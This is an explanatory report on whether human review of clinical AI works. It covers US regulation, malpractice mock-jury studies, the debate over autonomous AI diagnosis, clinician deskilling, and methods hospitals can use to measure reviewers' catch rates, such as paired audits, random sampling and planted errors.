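In the US, decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. Finally, it must let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

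FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), developers should describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, which data they used, and what is missing or uncertain about the patient. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criteria, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also warns that urgency increases automation bias.

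The algorithm that read Busch's ECG does not meet the first criterion, so it needed FDA clearance. But under the guidance, the agency would not regulate some software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. A language model that suggests a rare disease from typed notes could therefore reach clinicians without FDA review, provided they can check its reasoning. The same model would probably count as a device if it also analysed the patient's genetic variants.

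The test is easiest to meet when the basis for a recommendation is a document. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure, and the agency expects the user to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines the software draws on. When a system has learned from thousands of patients, the basis includes how much weight it gives each finding, and a clinician needs to be familiar with the disease to judge those weights.

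The guidance recommends that developers publish a system's accuracy and describe its training data. A clinician can learn from this how often the system's recommendations are right, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular one is. A clinician who accepts a recommendation because of the published accuracy is still relying primarily on the software. References don't solve this problem either, as DeepRare's weighing errors showed.

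The criterion also depends on what the developer intends the software to do. The guidance says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A more demanding test would give the intended users some wrong recommendations about diseases they have never seen and count how many they reject. Judging by the planted-error experiments, many products would have difficulty passing.

The US rules may change. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that it contains 26 questions. Under the FDA paper's main proposals, described in Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, requirements would depend on a device's autonomy and how much its output matters to the patient. Developers would also put the device through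 a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training. This would test the AI's own performance, so less would depend on the clinician's ability to correct it.

### Mock jurors and the cost of disagreeing

A clinician who is legally allowed to override an AI may still be afraid to do so. Bettelheim (November 2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study behind the report, by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2025.

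The researchers gave 1,334 US adults short accounts of lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. The table gives the results for the brain bleed. The last row comes from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by the software vendor AZmed, and the other rows come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

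| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned that half of its flags are false | 48.8% |

For the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it, compared with about 64% when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

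The radiologist was wrong in every case, so the result covers only doctors who are mistaken when they disagree with AI. It shows that jurors may judge a mistaken override more harshly than the same mistake without AI. Doctors who correctly reject a false flag seldom have an injured patient to sue them. The study did not test a case in which a doctor harmed a patient by acting on a false flag. Participants had far fewer details than a real jury, and Bettelheim reports that courts have set few precedents. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how people assign blame than of how often doctors would lose in court.

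Even so, a doctor who believes the headline has reason to accept more flags. If missing a disease is 20 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary work-up, the doctor should dismiss a rare-disease flag with a 2.8% chance of being right. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may treat the miss as 50 times as bad and order the work-up. The work-up may do little harm if the next step is a blood test, but it is worse for Toro-Tobon's thyroid patient, who would have a needless biopsy.

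Bernstein expects more defensive medicine of this kind, but the pressure could also make doctors accept a negative result. Participants were most lenient when the AI had also missed the bleed and they knew how often its negative results were wrong. Accepting a wrong negative is more dangerous than defensive medicine, because nobody then orders the test that would reveal the mistake.

Telling jurors how often the AI's flags are false could reduce the pressure on doctors to follow it. When jurors were told that half of the flags were false, the share siding with the patient fell to about what it was when the AI had missed the bleed. For most rare diseases, far more than half of flags are false, so a doctor who dismissed one might have a stronger defence if the court heard the figure.

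A follow-up study in *Nature Health* suggests that the order of work also affects how jurors judge liability. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. One group was told that the radiologist read the scan only after the AI did, and the other that the radiologist read it both before and after. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors were less likely to side against the radiologist who read the scan twice, a difference of almost 50%. Reading the scan before the AI does may therefore protect a clinician in court, although there is little evidence that it protects patients.

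Doctors' organisations want developers to carry more of the risk. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups urged this on the FDA in October, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. In November the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

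If a liability shield covered doctors who followed bad AI advice but not those who mistakenly rejected good advice, accepting the AI's answer would almost always be the legally safe choice. A shield that covered documented, reasonable decisions to accept or reject the AI's advice would leave clinicians freer to disagree.

### Could required review lower quality?

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that the physician's final say may soon do patients more harm than good. Their paper, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care*, contends that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do better than physicians who use AI, because people who try to correct a more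 accurate system will often overrule it wrongly. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Two of the four have a commercial interest in that outcome. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online medical service. The other two are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow. Physicians' organisations have interests too, since their members' income and standing depend partly on keeping the final say. These interests are a reason to look closely at how each side uses its evidence, though they don't settle who is right.

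Advisory Board describes one comparison the article cites, in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in about 16% of 302. The gap is approximate because the two sides had different numbers of cases. The AI was wrong in 40% of its cases, which leaves errors for a reviewer to catch, but if its errors were unrelated to the internists', they would know the answer in only 16% of those cases. Even if they corrected every one of those, review would lower accuracy if they also changed more than about one in nine of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Since people and AI tend to find the same cases hard, it would probably take even fewer such changes to lower accuracy.

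The evidence that review makes things worse is less consistent. The article cites a 2024 study in which doctors who used AI did significantly worse than the AI alone. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's lead over the physicians who used it was not significant. In the g-AMIE study, which comes closest to the kind of review regulators have in mind, physicians' edits worsened the AI's diagnoses more often than they improved them, though chance variation in the ratings could explain some of that.

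*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative AI system, and that the tasks cover only part of medical practice. Practice might make physicians better at working with AI, but it might also make them quicker to agree with it, which would raise their scores without making them better at catching errors.

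The claim about autonomous care goes beyond what any of these studies showed. Written cases begin after somebody has collected the findings, and Chen and colleagues found that a correct diagnosis can follow unsafe decisions. To show that required review lowers the quality of care, researchers would have to randomly assign real patients to AI alone or to the same AI with a physician's approval, and compare outcomes. The Utah pilots will provide some experience of care without prior approval, but they have no such comparison group, and experience with refills and acne cream is little evidence of how AI would handle undiagnosed disease. The *JAMA* article makes a good case for running that trial on low-risk tasks, but not yet for removing physicians from the diagnosis of serious illness.

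### Loss of skill

Emanuel and colleagues also expect the gap to widen because relying on AI will weaken physicians' skills. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

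Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error that puts it between 1.6 and 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods, even though the researchers adjusted for some of their characteristics. The centres were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those done with AI, so hurry or tiredness could explain part of the decline. Doctors may also have paid less attention on days without the software because they had grown used to its help, which is different from losing an ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands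 of procedures.

If the effect is real, both sides can cite it. Emanuel and colleagues take it as a reason to expect less from physicians in future. A hospital could equally take it as a reason to have clinicians do some cases unaided, though patients in those cases would go without whatever benefit the AI brings. Relying on clinicians to catch the AI's errors makes little sense if they get no practice doing the work themselves.

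Most clinicians have no skill in diagnosing rare diseases to lose, but they could still lose the ordinary skills that an AI's answer depends on, such as hearing a murmur or noticing that a patient's account doesn't fit the chart.

### Systems that don't need an expert reviewer

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reaches a conclusion close to Emanuel's by a different argument. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate medical AI, so regulators shouldn't make its safety depend on them. While clinicians stay in the loop, hospitals should give them clear, limited tasks and proper support. In the longer term, developers should build and test AI to work safely where there is little medical expertise, and experts should check random samples of its output.

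The experiments with planted errors support Price's account of the problem. So does one of his own examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. Testing at a second hospital revealed this flaw, which a doctor reading one X-ray could hardly have discovered.

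His argument also reveals an odd incentive in US law: a developer may avoid FDA regulation by saying that clinicians will review the output, but has to go through it if the system is designed to be safe without them. Price wants the FDA to require evidence of how a system performs with minimal supervision. This would be useful even when the developer promises clinician review, because the reviewer may not catch much.

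His solution is weaker for rare diseases. Suppose an AI assesses 100,000 patients a year, one in 40,000 of whom has a particular disease, and experts check a random tenth of the records. They would see a patient with that disease about once every four years. If the AI had diagnosed a more common disease instead, they might miss the error unless they knew the patient's later diagnosis. Testing before release is limited by the same shortage of patients. Price also concedes that many smaller hospitals lack the staff and money to test AI themselves, although they have the fewest experts to serve as reviewers.

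### Responsibility for the decision

The AMA calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists physicians, and the American College of Physicians says AI "should not replace physician decision-making". In August 2026, the AMA published a framework listing responsibilities it considers lasting, including clinical judgement and human connection. Its chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the *JAMA* article by asking whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" amounts to practising medicine.

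That is a fair question about what medicine includes, but it isn't evidence that physicians improve an AI's diagnoses. Jolene Ackerson of Optum Advisory comes closer to offering some in Advisory Board's article. While working in intensive care, she acted more than once on a feeling that something was wrong when the data showed a stable patient, and she believes the outcome would otherwise have been different. Clinicians do notice things that no record contains. But people remember the hunches that came true, and nobody counted how many led to pointless tests.

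Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make a stronger case in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, because it doesn't depend on physicians being more accurate than AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that they accept AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They argue that choosing what to do next means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and that the correct answer depends on the patient's goals and circumstances. They write that departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and that someone has to be accountable for it. Parsons reports no financial interest, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

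One reason for a clinician to keep the final say is that the threshold for investigating a flag depends on what the patient wants. An AI may estimate the chance of disease better than any clinician, but patients differ in how they feel about an invasive test, a long journey to a specialist or a few more years of life. Two patients with the same 3% chance can reasonably choose differently, and the clinician needs no experience of the disease to ask them what they want.

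Parsons and Rodman also claim that clinicians who will answer for the result weigh options differently from a system with nothing to lose. The evidence for this is mixed. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling physicians they were fully responsible had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The mock-jury results suggest that a personal stake could push clinicians towards tests that protect them more than the patient. A doctor who expects to see the patient again may well take more care, but none of these studies tested that.

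They themselves say that accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision". A clinician who has never seen the disease can use the AI's estimate to reason about whether the patient should have a biopsy, but can do little to improve that estimate except supply a finding the AI lacked or arrange a test. The argument therefore supports giving clinicians and patients the final say over treatment much more strongly than it supports letting a clinician replace the AI's diagnosis just because they doubt it.

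It is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's liability shield, since a physician who keeps the decision but is protected from its consequences has less of the stake that Parsons and Rodman consider essential. Liability could instead depend on what each party controls. A developer would be liable for a system that was less accurate than the developer had stated. A clinician would be liable for failing to examine the patient, pass on what they found, or explain the options. Ames could fairly have been held liable for a decision not to offer Busch imaging, but not for a hidden pattern in the ECG that he had no way to check.

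## How can a hospital tell whether its human review works?

A hospital can comply with the rules on human review without learning whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Gaube and colleagues warn that appointing people to oversee an AI can create an illusion of control. The easiest figures to collect are how often clinicians override the AI and how often they agree with it, but neither shows whether the review works.

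Suppose two clinics each review 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Clinicians at both override 100 answers, so both clinics report 90% agreement. At the first clinic, 60 of the overrides correct an error and 40 replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so accuracy rises to 92%. At the second, clinicians override at random, which means 10 of their overrides fall on errors and 90 on correct answers. Even if they correct all 10 errors, accuracy falls to 82%.

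Hospitals can also miscount overrides. Park and colleagues had earlier used log data to report an override rate of 61.9% for the Seoul alerts, but they found a rate of 92.9% when they read patients' charts. The rates differed partly because physicians had re-entered prescriptions that the log recorded as withdrawn.

A sudden change in how often reviewers agree with the AI is still worth investigating, and it is easy to track. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes software that tracks agreement across hospitals without requiring the correct diagnoses. Its developers have so far tested it only in simulation, with four readers at each of two sites. If agreement drops, the AI may have got worse, or the patients or staff may have changed. Someone has to establish the correct diagnoses to find out which.

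### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit for hospitals to carry out before they adopt a language model. Clinicians record their own diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI's. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the AI on the same information and score both answers against a reference standard chosen beforehand. These are the results for a hypothetical 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
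|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), or about seven in 1,000. Both are actually wrong in 15 in 1,000 (1.5%, with a margin of error from 0.9% to 2.5%), so their errors coincide more often than they would by chance.

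The table also shows how much a reviewer could contribute. Clinicians working alone had the right answer for 60 of the AI's 75 errors, or 80%. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, the figure would have been 90.5%. But they were also wrong in 80 cases that the AI got right, so if they always insisted on their own diagnosis, they would add more errors than they corrected. The table can't show how often they would defer to the AI, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using it.

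They suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed a preset limit, for example 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were unrelated. The limit is hard to apply. They calculate that a clinician and an AI with unrelated errors would clearly pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. The limit is also a poor guide when the clinician is much less accurate than the AI. A clinician who is wrong 60% of the time could meet it and still be right in only 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

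A hospital can conveniently collect the records during a silent trial, in which the AI runs on real patients but clinicians don't see its answers. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends a silent trial before live use of AI for Alzheimer's disease. But clinicians order tests for the diseases they suspect. If only the AI suspects amyloidosis, nobody orders the imaging, and the evaluators may score a correct answer as a false alarm. Somebody outside the trial therefore has to follow up serious disagreements, which also protects the patients.

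After the AI goes live, the hospital can ask clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer in a random sample of cases. There is little evidence that this prevents errors, but it is the only way to learn what the clinicians would have said without the AI. It added about a minute per case in Everett's trial, so 1,000 cases would take about 16 extra hours of clinicians' time.

Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these four counts for a language model and its own unaided clinicians.

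### Sampling acceptances as well as overrides

A hospital can also have experts judge a random sample of past decisions. Sampling only the overrides, which are fewer than the acceptances, is enough to show whether reviewers make the AI's answers more or less accurate, since accepting an answer changes nothing. Finding the errors that reviewers missed requires sampling the acceptances, because all of those errors are there.

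Here is an invented example with 10,000 reviewed cases, in which clinicians always supply the right answer when they override an error.

| Decision | Cases | Sampled | AI wrong in sample | Estimated AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 500 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Acceptance | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 190 |

When reviewers overrode the AI, they corrected about 200 errors and changed about 300 correct answers to wrong ones. The errors they missed appear only among the answers they accepted. There were an estimated 190 of these, so reviewers caught 51% of the AI's errors. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on four errors found in the sample. The true number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 75 to 480, which would put the catch rate between 73% and 30%. The hospital should therefore sample many more acceptances than overrides.

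The sample has to be random. Checking only cases with warning signs, as Amoei and colleagues prefer, should find more errors per hour but can't show how many remain in the other cases.

It also helps to record what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, a clinician who abandoned a correct diagnosis looks the same in the log as one who agreed with the AI from the start. For an AI that grades prostate biopsies, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends logging the model version, the AI's output, the final diagnosis, and whether and why the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output.

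The experts shouldn't know which answer came from the AI, because panels may find more fault with clinicians when they start from the AI's advice. The experts also need to agree with each other. In a planned trial of an AI that answers heart patients' questions, two experts will separately review a random 20% of its answers each week, and a senior clinician will settle disagreements (*Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*). The protocol requires the two experts to reach a kappa of at least 0.80, while reviewers in Seoul reached 0.28 when they judged physicians' responses.

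Even good experts may have to wait for the outcome. *Validation is not enough* estimates that hospitals learn within hours or days whether a patient needed intensive care, but can take weeks to confirm sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Confirming a rare disease can take a year or more.

### Planting errors with known answers

A hospital can test its human review with cases in which it has planted errors, because it already knows the right answers. Dutch hospital pharmacies already test their prescription checks this way. *National monitor for the quality of medication surveillance* (Beex-Oosterhuis and de Vogel, 2024) describes a programme that emails pharmacies two fictitious patients every three months, each based on a real patient, with deliberate errors in the medication list. The pharmacies have a month to report what they find and later receive feedback. About 55% of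 the country's hospital pharmacies take part. When 57 pharmacies handled test patients of this kind, they detected 59% of the errors.

Those pharmacists knew they were being tested, so they may have been more careful than usual. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing 100 old mammograms into a hospital's normal work. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. The researchers gave each case a made-up name and number and kept the radiologists' reports on it out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The researchers suggest hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks, though they found it laborious to set up.

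Airports have done this on a much larger scale. Their software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A screener who reports a suspicious item finds out at once whether it was a test and, if so, has to inspect the bag again without the added image. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who did well on these tests were more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.

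The scores still overstated the screeners' ability, because screeners detected more of the added images than of the smuggled items. Some added images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise others. As scores approached 90%, the tests also became worse at distinguishing good screeners from poor ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens. A hospital would likewise need to keep replacing its planted errors, preferably with mistakes its own AI has made.

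A hospital can measure a department's performance much sooner than an individual clinician's. A rough measure of one screener's performance required about 100 test images, and a score reliable enough to justify consequences such as compulsory retraining required more than 150. If tests make up 2% of cases, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need about 250 working days to reach 100 tests. A department of 50 such clinicians would reach that total in a week.

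Fictitious patients are the safest way to test the review of images, drafted messages and notes, provided that nothing a clinician does can trigger a real order. But clinicians can't examine a fictitious patient, so these tests leave out one of their main advantages over the AI. If the hospital plants a false AI answer in a real patient's record, the software must reveal that it is false before anyone acts on it, then show the real answer. Emergencies should be exempt. The hospital also has to include correct AI answers on similar cases, so that it can measure how many good answers reviewers reject as well as how many false ones they catch.

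A hospital that tests only its software doesn't learn how well its reviewers work. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that almost 3,000 US hospitals used in 2024. Staff enter fictitious patients and unsafe drug orders into the hospital's live system, and the score is the share of orders that trigger a warning. The test doesn't measure whether a prescriber would heed the warning. But the results show why hospitals can't rely on tests done elsewhere. One company's drug database scored 94% with every alert switched on, while hospitals that had installed it averaged between 61% and 69%, depending on the year.

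### How many errors are enough?

An accurate AI makes so few errors that a hospital struggles to measure what share of them its reviewers catch. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 cases contain about 20 errors. If reviewers catch six, the estimated catch rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%.

| AI errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Cases needed at a 2% error rate |
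|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% | 20,000 |

The hospital would have the same trouble deciding whether review helps overall. Suppose the reviewers who corrected six errors also changed 15 correct answers to wrong ones. If each of these 21 overrides were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the hospital couldn't confidently conclude that review does more harm than good.

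If the hospital plants 400 errors, the experts don't have to judge 20,000 cases to find that many. But it has to plant them slowly, or the low-prevalence effect will weaken and reviewers may look better than they are.

No hospital has enough patients with a single rare disease to tell whether its human review works for that disease. If an AI gets about a third of such cases wrong, as DeepRare did, it takes roughly 280 patients to produce 100 errors, twice as many as a calibration check would need. Hospitals would have to pool their cases in a national or international registry that records the AI's answer, the clinician's answer and the eventual diagnosis. The registry would still leave out patients whose disease both the clinician and the AI missed and who were never correctly diagnosed.

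Constructed cases avoid that gap, because the organisers know the diagnosis. One model is PERFORMS, a breast-screening self-assessment scheme that sends the same difficult mammograms to readers at many sites. *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014) reports on three sets of 120 cases, each read by about 700 people. A similar set for rare diseases could pair confirmed cases with mistakes that AI systems have made on them. It should also include many patients whose similar symptoms have common causes, or clinicians will soon learn to expect something rare.

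### When to change, narrow or drop the review

Before it collects results, a hospital should decide which ones would lead it to act. There is no standard to copy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measurements should trigger action as a question for future research.

The hospital should *change* the review if its clinicians have the knowledge to catch errors but don't use it. In the paired audit, clinicians working without the AI gave the right answer in 60 of the 75 cases it got wrong. If they caught only 15 of the errors when they could see the AI's answers, the hospital could give them more time or show them the evidence before the AI's verdict, and then test them again.

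The hospital should narrow the review if clinicians improve some of the AI's answers and make others worse. For example, they might correct the AI on common heart conditions but reject its correct diagnoses of rare ones. The hospital could let them change a common diagnosis on their own judgement, but require a test or a specialist's opinion before they reject a diagnosis of a treatable rare disease.

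Where the law allows, a hospital should drop a review step if it does more harm than good even on the most favourable reading of the results, with each error weighted by how much it would hurt the patient. A better screen or more training is unlikely to make the step worthwhile if clinicians are seldom right when the AI is wrong. Catching six errors out of 20 would be too uncertain a result to justify dropping the step. If the hospital did drop it, clinicians would still examine patients and discuss treatment with them, and experts would still need to check samples of the AI's answers.

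Hospital pharmacies offer a precedent for changing reviewers. In *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists*, researchers required certified checkers of patients' medication trays to be at least 99.8% accurate, even at the lower end of the margin of error. Trained technicians scored 99.89% and pharmacists 99.52%. According to Medical Xpress' *Tech-check-tech* (2007), research led by Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and the University of California, San Francisco, played a key role in California's decision to let technicians take over these checks. The California Code of Regulations' *Technicians in Hospitals with Clinical Pharmacy Programs* limits this to patients whose orders a pharmacist has already approved. Matching pills to an order is much simpler than judging a diagnosis, but California replaced the more highly qualified reviewer after researchers had measured both groups'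 accuracy.

### Why a model update restarts the measurement

A catch rate applies to one group of clinicians and one version of the AI. Suppose an update to the AI in the paired audit fixes 35 of the 60 errors that clinicians would have caught and none of the 15 that clinicians also made. The AI's accuracy rises from 92.5% to 96%, but clinicians alone now have the right answer for only 25 of its 40 remaining errors, or 63% instead of 80%. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift". It can also happen without an update, as clinicians learn to defer to the AI, so the hospital should repeat its measurements from time to time even if the AI hasn't changed.

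They want named staff to order a new audit after any significant version change, and admit that this will be hardest when developers update often. A department with 1,000 cases a month and an AI that is wrong 2% of the time would need 20 months to collect 400 errors, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

A bank of past cases with confirmed diagnoses would speed this up. The hospital can run the new version on all of them before switching to it, see which answers have changed, and give clinicians a sample that includes the new errors. It has to keep adding recent cases, because the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones and clinicians may remember them.

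Few hospitals seem to do anything like this. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few studies of live monitoring, mostly in wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology. A hospital has the most power to change this when it buys the system. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to demand access to the logs and the right to run silent trials. A buyer could also ask for notice of each update and permission to keep the old version until the new one has passed.
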